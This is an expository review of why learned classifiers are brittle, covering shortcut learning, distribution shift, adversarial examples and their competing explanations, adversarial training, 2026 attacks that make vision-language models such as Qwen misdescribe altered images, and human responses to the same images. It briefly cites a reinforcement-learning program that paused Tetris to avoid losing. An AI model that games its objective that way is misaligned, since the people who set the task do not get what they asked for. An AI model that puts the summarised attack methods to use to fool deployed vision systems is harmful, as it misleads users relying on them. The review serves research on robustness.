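# Brittleness of learned associations compared with human conceptual understanding: what distribution shift reveals

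## Learned associations, changed inputs and the comparison with people

Machine-learning systems learn regularities from examples or reward, and those regularities may not hold outside training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that recognises cows well in pasture but fails on a cow at the beach, because it had learned to rely partly on grass. People also react faster to an object in its usual surroundings, but their performance drops much less when the surroundings change.

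Researchers call a learned system brittle when it scores well on inputs like those it was trained on but badly after a change that looks minor to a person. They usually study brittleness by deliberately changing the inputs and measuring how much performance drops, in machines and sometimes in people. The results matter to anyone who wants to use a classifier in a new setting. They also bear on an older question in psychology and philosophy, whether thinking could consist of associations alone or also needs concepts.

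### Learning from examples and from reward

Supervised learning trains a system on pairs of an input x, such as a photograph, and the label y that the system should give it. The system is a function f with many adjustable numbers, which in a deep neural network are the weights of the connections between many layers of simple units. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and gradient descent then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, the network gives mostly correct labels. Nobody specifies which features of the input it should use, so it can use any that lower the loss. A learned association is the resulting link between features of the input and an output.

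Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism* that the labels do not have to come from a human annotator. A large language model learns to predict missing words, and the text supplies the right answers.

In reinforcement learning there are no labels. An agent finds itself in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and lands in a new state. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return:

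G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reward can come long after the moves that led to it; in chess, only the final result counts. Temporal-difference learning addresses this by training the system to predict how promising a position is, using its own later predictions as targets for earlier ones. Rothschild observes that the reinforcement problem then contains a supervised one. Associations between features of a board or screen and an action can form there in the same way.

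### Two rules that training cannot tell apart

Let P be the distribution that produces the training examples. The expected error of a rule f on P is the probability that f gets a fresh example wrong:

err(f, P) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from P.

Developers estimate this number on a test set split off at random from the same pool of data. Such a test is in-distribution, or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed), and learning theory offers guarantees for this case. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that no guarantee exists in general for out-of-distribution inputs, which come from some other distribution Q.

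A toy problem from Geirhos and colleagues shows why. Each image contains a star or a moon. In training, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners, so a rule based on either shape or position can classify the training images correctly.

| Where the shapes appear | Error of the shape rule | Error of the corner rule |
|---|---|---|
| As in training (P) | 0 | 0 |
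| Every shape equally often in every corner (Q) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Stars and moons with corners swapped | 0 | 1 |

More data from P would not help, since every example from P fits both rules. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on such images, it did very well on new images of the same sort but dropped to random guessing when location no longer indicated the answer, because it had learned to rely on the corners. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have learned this rule. So the network's design helped determine which of the two rules it learned.

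With noisy data, the two rules may no longer tie, and the wrong one can have the lower error on P. Suppose the shape, as drawn, gives the right label 95% of the time and the corner gives it 99% of the time. A training process that minimises error on P should then select the corner rule.

### What can change

Distribution shift means that the test distribution Q differs from the training distribution P. The joint distribution can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x) = P(y)P(x | y), and the standard kinds of shift are defined by which factor changes.

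Covariate shift changes the inputs while the correct label for any given input stays the same. Label shift changes how often each label occurs, though each class looks as it did before. For example, a classifier that mislabels 2% of stars and 20% of moons has an error rate of 11% when the two are equally common, and the same classifier has an error rate of 18.2% when 90% of the images are moons. Concept shift changes the link between input and label, as when a phrase that used to mark junk mail starts to appear in ordinary letters.

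The type of shift depends on which features are considered. In the toy problem, each whole image has the same correct label under P and Q, so the designer sees covariate shift. For a network that relies on the corner, the relationship between cue and label changes, because the corner predicts the label every time under P but only half the time under Q.

Inputs chosen by an adversary are a harsher case, because the adversary can search for whatever the trained model gets wrong. Worst-case error then matters more than average error. Adversarial examples, such as photographs altered too slightly for people to see, are inputs of this kind.

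Reinforcement learning has more parts that can change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

The first covers the starting state, and the second covers the agent's observation o of that state. The third covers how the policy is executed, which can change if engineers round the weights to save memory. The last two cover the dynamics, which determine the next state s′, and the reward r. Changed starting states and observations resemble changed inputs in supervised learning, and a changed reward rule resembles a changed link between input and label. An opponent who looks for weaknesses corresponds to the adversary in supervised learning. A shift is a change in the rule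 behind the events, so if obstacles always move one cell per step, there is no shift, however varied the scenes, until someone makes them move two.

Monitoring the inputs does not always reveal a shift. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but its camera now mirrors the scene, so it still observes "left" 70% of the time. In their experiments with three standard algorithms in small grid worlds, the algorithms' ranking depended on which component the researchers changed. A result about one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence about the others.

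### Associations and concepts

Associative learning was a theory in psychology long before it was a technique in computing. In classical conditioning, Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell that regularly preceded food. In operant conditioning, actions with good consequences become more frequent, which is how Thorndike's cats learned to lift a lever that opened their box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* describes an association as a direct causal link between two mental states, so that activating one activates the other. Someone who associates green with toucans tends to think of one after the other. Believing that a particular toucan is green has a structure that this link lacks, because the belief attributes a property to a bird and can be false.

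Concepts, by contrast, are the building blocks of thoughts (Margolis and Laurence, 2023, *Concepts*). Many theorists add that the blocks must recombine freely, a condition known as the generality constraint (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Anyone who can think that birds fly and that stones sink should also be able to think that stones fly. Animal researchers often use a looser test, whether behaviour generalises across a whole category or follows an abstract relation such as "same". A working definition of a concept that fits both traditions is an internal representation that picks out the same kind of thing or relation across contexts and supports inference about new cases.

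When children hear about an animal that was born a skunk but came to look and behave like a cat, they insist that it is still a skunk. If they had only linked appearances to names, they would have called it a cat. But people also keep prototypes, remembered examples and stereotypes alongside each concept, and they misapply concepts they clearly have. One wrong answer from a person or a machine is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

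In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that association was not enough for thought. They objected that neural networks treated learning as a kind of statistical modelling, and that sensitivity to frequencies would not produce the systematic rules that thought requires. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers still saw principled reasons why networks could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example.

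Rothschild holds that this argument from weakness no longer works. Systems trained by much the same method of gradual error correction can now converse, generate images, solve olympiad mathematics and beat people at chess and Go. Associationists since Thorndike had hoped for a single learning mechanism for every domain. The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton objects that supervised learning does not happen in nature. Rothschild replies that brains may construct their own targets by predicting the next moment of experience, and that dopamine signals track errors in predicted reward. The evidence for this reply is only suggestive.

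Rothschild's associationism is also modest. Rothschild grants that the successes depend on architectures no classical associationist imagined, that human learners may have inborn biases about number, agents and space, and that deep networks trained on observations of physical systems do not recover Newton's laws. Ilievski and colleagues think some of Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique survives. People who have learned a concept recognise unusual instances of it and can partly put it into words. They also explain events by causes, whereas statistical learners mostly work from correlations.

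The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rothschild's thesis is about the process of learning, and the product of that process may not be associative at all. A network shaped by millions of small corrections may do something much more like reasoning when it runs. Success on hard tasks therefore refutes the claim that such training is too weak, but it does not show which rule a particular network learned. Finding that out requires inputs for which the candidate rules give different outputs.

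### Comparing people and machines fairly

Such tests usually compare machines with people, and the comparison is easy to get wrong. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is underlying knowledge or ability, and performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. A native speaker who blurts out "swimmed" still knows the verb. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so poor motor control may have hidden what they knew. Separating competence from performance can also confirm that a difference in competence is real. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the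 grammar.

In a fair comparison, machines and people should have the same task and the same permitted answers, since a classifier must choose from a fixed list while a person can say "some sort of pattern". Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, add that viewing time needs attention, because people's accuracy depends on how long they see an image and many networks have no equivalent. Prior experience is harder to equalise, because an adult has a lifetime of seeing and a network may have been trained on only one dataset. People also tire. Human performance also needs to be measured. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring others against an inflated picture of human ability.

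The choice of test images can change how people and machines compare. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs until people could no longer name the object. The last small reduction cut people's recognition rate by 71 percentage points on average, but machine-vision systems' rate by only 14, and the team concluded that human vision used features which the machines lacked. But the crops were chosen at the point where people began to fail. When Funke and colleagues let a network find its own smallest recognisable crops, a further small reduction lowered the probability it assigned to the right answer by 0.99. This suggests that networks also fail abruptly, although they need different fragments from people.

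The second reversal concerns judging whether two shapes are the same. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on this task, and the networks stayed at or near chance. Even a million examples did not help on one problem that people grasp from six. Firestone considered other explanations for the failure and judged the difference from people to be real for those architectures. But Funke and colleagues used a larger standard network already trained on ordinary photographs, and it reached high accuracy with 28,000 training images. With only 1,000 images, sameness was still harder for it than spatial relations. Nobody knows whether a human visual system without a lifetime of practice would show the same difficulty.

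High scores deserve just as much suspicion. Funke and colleagues also trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it scored 99.95%, against 88.4% for people. When the team changed the colour of the lines without retraining, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while people shown white lines instead of black scored 90.5%. The team did not test people on most of the other variants, assuming they would cope. A second network, restricted to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, still got close to 90% on the original task, apparently because it could recognise open outlines by a loose end on a short line. The first network did not depend on that cue, since it did well on images that obscured it, but it remains unclear what it did use.

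### Shortcut learning

Geirhos and colleagues trace failures of this sort to a single cause, the use of shortcuts. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails once some incidental regularity is gone. Only some possible rules fit the training data, fewer also pass an in-distribution test, and fewer still work as the designer intended when conditions change. Because shortcuts pass the in-distribution test, a standard benchmark cannot expose them.

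A model learns a shortcut when the data offer one, such as cows that nearly always stand on grass, and the model relies on whatever feature is enough for the training task. The architecture, data, loss function and optimiser together determine which feature is easiest to learn. Larger datasets seldom remove shortcuts, because they tend to carry the same biases. Geirhos and colleagues apply the same explanation to reinforcement learning, where one program paused Tetris to avoid losing, and at least in part to adversarial examples. It would also apply to a grid puzzle solved by a rule that its author never intended.

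"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes shortcuts in animals and students too. Rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze were smelling the paint, though this story rests on a personal communication. A pupil who memorises a chapter can outscore one who understands it if the exam is multiple choice. The paper adapts Morgan's Canon, a maxim from comparative psychology, to argue that a machine should not be credited with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain the result. Firestone warns against the opposite error of denying an ability because of one failure. In practice, both warnings are reasons to run another test with the suspected cue or constraint removed.

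Which solution counts as intended depends on the observer, as Geirhos and colleagues admit, so one could call any failure a shortcut after the fact. The diagnosis becomes testable when someone names the cue in advance. If it is right, the cue should predict the label in the training data. Removing or reversing the cue should hurt the model's performance more than an equally large change that leaves it alone, and retraining on data where the cue no longer helps should reduce the failure.

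## Image classifiers misled by changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that imperceptible changes to a photograph can make a network misclassify it, contrary to what computer-vision researchers had assumed. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing, and found such a change for every image they tried in every network they studied. AlexNet, whose 2012 contest win had set off the deep learning boom, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". People could hardly tell these from the originals, though later experiments found that such changes can slightly sway human guesses too.

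The direction of the change affected accuracy far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to small images of handwritten digits that people could barely read them, yet the network still classified 51% correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, but computed for the particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Some of the altered images also misled networks that were not used to make them. Digits altered to fool one small network gave another network with a different layout a 20.3% error rate, while larger random noise caused no errors. The effect persisted when the second network was trained on entirely different examples, so the weakness could not be only an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of possible images, which random sampling almost never hits.

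### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes mislead deep networks because the networks are too simple in one respect, behaving too much like linear functions. Early guesses had blamed the networks' complexity.

Their argument starts with a classifier that multiplies each input number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products:

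s(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Suppose an adversary may change each input by at most ε, the perturbation size. If δᵢ is the change to input i, the score moves by the sum of all the products wᵢδᵢ. Each product is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, and it then equals ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible shift is therefore

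ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. No single input moves by more than ε, but the total grows with the number of inputs.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so n = 150,528. Suppose these numbers are scaled to run from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01 (some positive, some negative), and ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. The score then shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, this shift can lower the classifier's confidence in the right class from 95% to 5%. If the pixel changes have random signs instead, most of the products cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of n. It is then about 0.015, which leaves the 95% almost unchanged. This is why a network can classify heavily noisy images correctly and still fail on a faint pattern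 that fits its weights.

The calculation depends on the weights staying the same size as inputs are added. If doubling the number of pixels halved every weight, the largest possible shift would not grow.

Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated each network as if it were linear near a given image, using the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. They needed only one such calculation to alter each image. At ε = 0.25, a network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change that large is visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.

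The linear account also suggested why the examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights, so a change in a direction that misleads one should mislead another. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both erred on an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Once a change pointed in a harmful direction, the wrong answer also persisted over a wide range of sizes, so the errors were not confined to tiny pockets of possible inputs.

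Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such classifiers had not learned the concepts that determine the right label. They compared them to a Potemkin village, a façade that convinces visitors only if they keep to the expected route. The linear argument supports that conclusion less than it might seem to, because it applies to any weighted sum over many inputs, whatever the weights stand for. A linear detector that used exactly the features people use could have the same weakness.

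Later work also found the account incomplete for deep networks. Many of them are linear only within separate regions of the space of images, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find where a straight path crosses from one region to the next. Paths towards adversarial images crossed many regions, more than paths in random directions did. The gradient finds damaging directions, but the network does not behave as a single linear function along them.

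### Predictive patterns that people do not see

A more unsettling explanation is that the faint patterns are real evidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

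E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Suppose a measure of ear shape has an average y·f of 0.9 and the adversary can lower it by 0.3. That leaves 0.6, so the feature remains useful. A faint texture might average 0.2, but if the adversary can lower it by 0.5, it falls to −0.3 and indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training leads the classifier to use both features, since both lower the average loss.

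Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such non-robust features exist in standard datasets. They slightly altered a training image, say of a dog, so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". A person would still see a dog with the wrong label. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on normal images with correct labels.

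In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose each new label at random, so the visible content of the image was almost no help in predicting it. In the other, they gave each class a fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labeled cats. The second version is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible animal would label normal dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong.

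| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On both CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, networks trained on images that looked mislabelled to people learned something that carried over to ordinary images. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs.

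In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mostly kept the features used by a network already trained to resist attack. A network trained on these images by the usual method also had some resistance, so changing the data alone had made it less vulnerable.

Non-robust features do not fit the notion of a shortcut well. A classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows can fail on an ordinary photograph of a cow somewhere else, but a non-robust feature can predict the label in every ordinary photograph and fail only when someone deliberately reverses it. Ilyas and colleagues therefore regard adversarial vulnerability as a human-centred problem, because people decide which changes should not matter and the training objective does not include that decision.

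### Are some adversarial examples plain bugs?

The experiment drew several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations carried faint traces of features that people also use, and found that these could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it too generalised to the normal test set. On this view, the original experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors, which can reveal what that model has learned.

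Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, posed the most direct challenge, using images altered to fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. The images fooled the targeted network 98.6% of the time. They produced the intended error in a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images altered in the standard way. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels. Training on the standard altered images gave 23.7% accuracy on normal images, and training on the new ones gave 2.5%. The second network had learned the wrong labels for the visible objects, because its training images contained nothing about the new class that another network could use.

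Another toy problem shows how a bug of this kind can arise. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with random noise in the pixels and about a tenth of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a standard network until it fitted almost all 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to make it misclassify nearly every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, and lost that robustness by memorising the wrong labels.

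Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such bugs exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. They pointed out that the examples from which a new network learned nothing were also the ones that did not transfer, as their theory would predict. If transferable examples exploit patterns in the data, repairing the quirks of individual networks will not remove those examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls examples that do not exploit such patterns "adversarial bugs".

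It is also unclear how much the non-robust features differ from the ones people use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many respond to small parts of familiar things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A classifier with a whisker detector could have learned something about cats even if the detector is easy to trigger artificially.

### Features that share space inside the network

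Since 2025, researchers have also looked for the cause in how networks store what they learn. A layer of a network represents an image as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. If each feature had its own direction at right angles to all the others, the layer could hold only d features. Networks appear to hold many more by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition might make networks vulnerable.

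Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. When a later layer reads feature j from the combined representation h, it gets

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ) over all other features i.

The second part, interference, stays small on natural images because only a few features are active at once. But if 200 features each overlap with feature j by 0.05, activating each at a strength of only 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, as much as if feature j were fully present. The arithmetic resembles the linear argument, with hidden features in place of pixels.

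Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then recover them. When the researchers made each feature rarer in the data, the networks packed more features together, which is known as superposition, and became easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attack reduced the packing. The features in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, can't be counted directly, so Gorton and Lewis used a second network to break its representation into separate components. This second network reconstructed the representations of attack-resistant versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also increased the number of active components in the last stage they examined from about 126 to 351.

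The toy experiments are good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability. The evidence from ResNet18 is weaker, since nobody knows how to change the amount of superposition in a real network without changing anything else. Even in the toy networks, superposition did not fully explain vulnerability, because some were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted the form of the attacks. They derived which change to the input should do the most harm in a small linear network, and a standard attack found very similar changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). When attacks designed for one network were used on another, their success rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks'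 arrangements of features became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, so the other explanations may also hold.

Gorton and Lewis also offer an explanation for the mislabelled images. If an attack works by activating many useful features at once, a network trained on attacked images could learn some of those features.

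The two accounts of adversarial failure have different implications for a network's concepts. If non-robust patterns cause the failure, the network has learned associations that people do not use. If interference causes it, the network may have learned many of the features that people do use, but stored them in a way that lets unrelated inputs activate them. That would be closer to a failure of performance than of competence. Both could happen in the same network, and a misclassified photograph does not show which caused the error.

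### Training on the worst permitted change

The main defence is adversarial training. Instead of lowering the average loss L on the training images as they are, it looks for weights θ that keep the loss low after the worst permitted change to each image:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y)], with no pixel value changed by more than ε.

The inner step searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, with its original label. The search must start again after each change to the weights, so the method takes a lot of computation. Developers of Go programs have tried the same idea, using adversarial opponents instead of altered images.

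In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9% by training the network on adversarial examples. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, which is expected if random changes mostly cancel out. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits, though it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs.

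In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared each of 186 defended models with an undefended network of the same or a similar design to measure the loss in ordinary accuracy. Accuracy under attack here means the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A stronger attack could lower this share further.

| Test set and perturbation size | Models | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
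|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The ImageNet comparisons all use the same architecture. Many of the others rely on a related one, so their losses are rougher estimates.

After more than a decade of work, the best defences still fail on a large minority of images when the changes are so small that people hardly notice them. The best CIFAR-10 model on Bunzel's list gets 93.6% of ordinary images right and 75.28% under attack, so an attacker can make the model misclassify about a fifth of the images it normally gets right. The list's CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024, and a newer model may have done better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading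 models on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images and reports that the strongest got 79.7% right on ordinary images and 62.3% under attack.

The theories predict some trade-off between robustness and accuracy. A network that has to ignore non-robust features loses information that helps on ordinary photographs, and one that has to reduce superposition can store fewer features. But the trade-off is not always mathematically necessary. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple problem in which one rule is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and adversarial training finds that rule while ordinary training does not.

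A network trained to resist small changes may still not sort objects as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, with one choosing "lion", for example, and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas the majority choice of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time.

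The four classifiers' average agreement with people had to be 50%, because when two classifiers give opposite answers to a question with two options, exactly one of them agrees with any given person. The experiment did find that none of the four stood out as agreeing with people more than the rest. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. So these networks share something with human vision, but being hard to fool with small changes has not given them human categories.

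### Vision-language models in 2026

Many current systems answer questions about an image in words instead of choosing a label from a fixed list. In these vision-language models, a visual encoder turns the image into a series of numerical vectors called tokens, which a language model uses to produce the answer. Tests on models with public weights show that small changes to an image can still mislead them, despite their broader training and richer output.

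In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered photographs so that two Qwen models would describe a different picture. They counted an object as completely replaced only if the model's answers named the new object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original was there. Another language model judged the answers.

| Perturbation size | Qwen3-VL: complete replacement | Qwen3-VL: new object confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL: complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: new object confirmed |
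|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

At 16/255, the rate of complete replacement for Qwen3-VL reached 72%. Video was more vulnerable. A change of at most 1/255, or one brightness step, completely replaced the content in 35.9% of clips.

Zhang and colleagues found that earlier attacks had rarely succeeded with changes of 4/255 or less because the attacks were too weak, not because the models were robust. The earlier attacks had mostly tried to force a particular sentence or match a summary of the whole image, while the new attack targeted the visual tokens at every position. Any claim that a model resists small changes likewise depends on the strength of the attacks used to test it.

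The wrong answers were often coherent. In one case, Qwen3-VL described a photograph of a dog as a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps of the original scene. The language model had combined content from both pictures into one plausible description, and a reader could not have told from it that anything was wrong.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested four smaller models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision. They used an ε of 0.05, or about 13/255, which is several times larger than the smallest sizes above. In 93% to 99.8% of cases, the altered image led to a description that a judging model considered different in meaning from the original one. Attempts to make a model describe a particular unrelated image succeeded much less often, from 2% of the time for Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% for Granite-Vision.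 Despite its low rate on this second test, Phi-3.5-Vision failed the first almost as often as the other models.

In both studies the attackers had full access to the part of the model they attacked, and Zhang and colleagues did not require their changes to survive compression or to work on other models. The rates therefore measure how fragile these models are in the worst case, not how often an attack would succeed against a commercial system whose weights are secret.

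An altered image can disturb a model's internal state even when the model still describes it correctly. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered 200 photographs by up to 16/255 to try to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe each of them as a coconut. The attack worked on 38. At intermediate points in the model, the researchers ranked all 152,064 entries in its vocabulary by how strongly the internal state favoured each as output. Where the visual information enters the language model, "coconut" had moved up 5,724 places for the images on which the attack worked and 3,619 places for those on which it failed. By the last layer, "coconut" was still 3,754 places higher than normal for the first group but 1,580 places lower than normal for the second. The language model had apparently corrected the disturbance in the second group, perhaps because what it had learned about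 likely descriptions outweighed the altered visual signal.

Arokiaraj and colleagues infer that the robustness of such models comes largely from the language part. Their evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one target phrase. By definition, the 153 images they call resistant were also images on which the first stage of the attack, aimed only at the visual encoder, fell short of its goal, so the encoder may explain some of the resistance. Nine other images provide clearer evidence because the first stage did reach its goal on them. "Coconut" still ranked higher than normal in the last layer for these images, but the word never appeared in the description.

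## People shown the same altered images

For years, the claim that adversarial examples do not fool people rested mostly on researchers looking at the altered images. Testing it properly is hard because the usual attack needs the gradient of the classifier's loss, which nobody can calculate for a brain. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) instead computed changes that misled ten networks at once, hoping that these changes would also affect people. They also put a layer in front of the networks that blurred the outer parts of each image, as the eye does.

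### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that interrupted processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". People make mistakes at this speed even on ordinary photographs, so even a weak effect from the alteration can change their error rate. The perturbation size was 32/255, which is visible on the screen but generally too small to change what an unhurried viewer would call the object.

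Any visible noise might cause errors, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed images with the same perturbation added upside down. This kept the amount and kind of noise the same, but the noise no longer lined up with the picture. Two networks not used to make the images gave the intended wrong answer 57% to 89% of the time when the perturbation was the right way up. The flipped version changed their answers less than 1.5% of the time. People also made more errors with the perturbation the right way up than with it flipped. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) republished these data and estimated the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points.

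In another condition, neither answer was correct. People might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" while sorting cats from dogs. They chose the targeted animal more than half the time, and the same happened when the choice was between spider and snake or between broccoli and cabbage. Poor image quality alone would not have favoured one wrong answer over the other.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest two reasons why viewers with more time were generally not fooled, though their experiment cannot establish which is right. Feedback connections in the visual cortex may correct a mistaken first impression, which would make people more robust than networks without such connections. Alternatively, people may be vulnerable to changes that attacks on these networks do not find.

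Some of the effect remained even when people had unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues let 50 people look at the cat and dog images for as long as they liked, and the error rate was 13.5% with the matched perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. They concede that a perturbation this large may simply have covered details that people needed.

### Choosing between two versions of one picture

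Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. The visible object was the same in both, so it could not guide the choice.

| Photograph | The two versions | Participants | Average shift from 50% towards the networks' prediction (95% interval) |
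|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | One altered to look more like a cat to the networks, one less | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Something else | One altered towards "cat", one with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Something else | One altered towards "cat", one towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The cat is one example, and the effect appeared for every class tested. It grew with the size of the change but was already present at 2/255.

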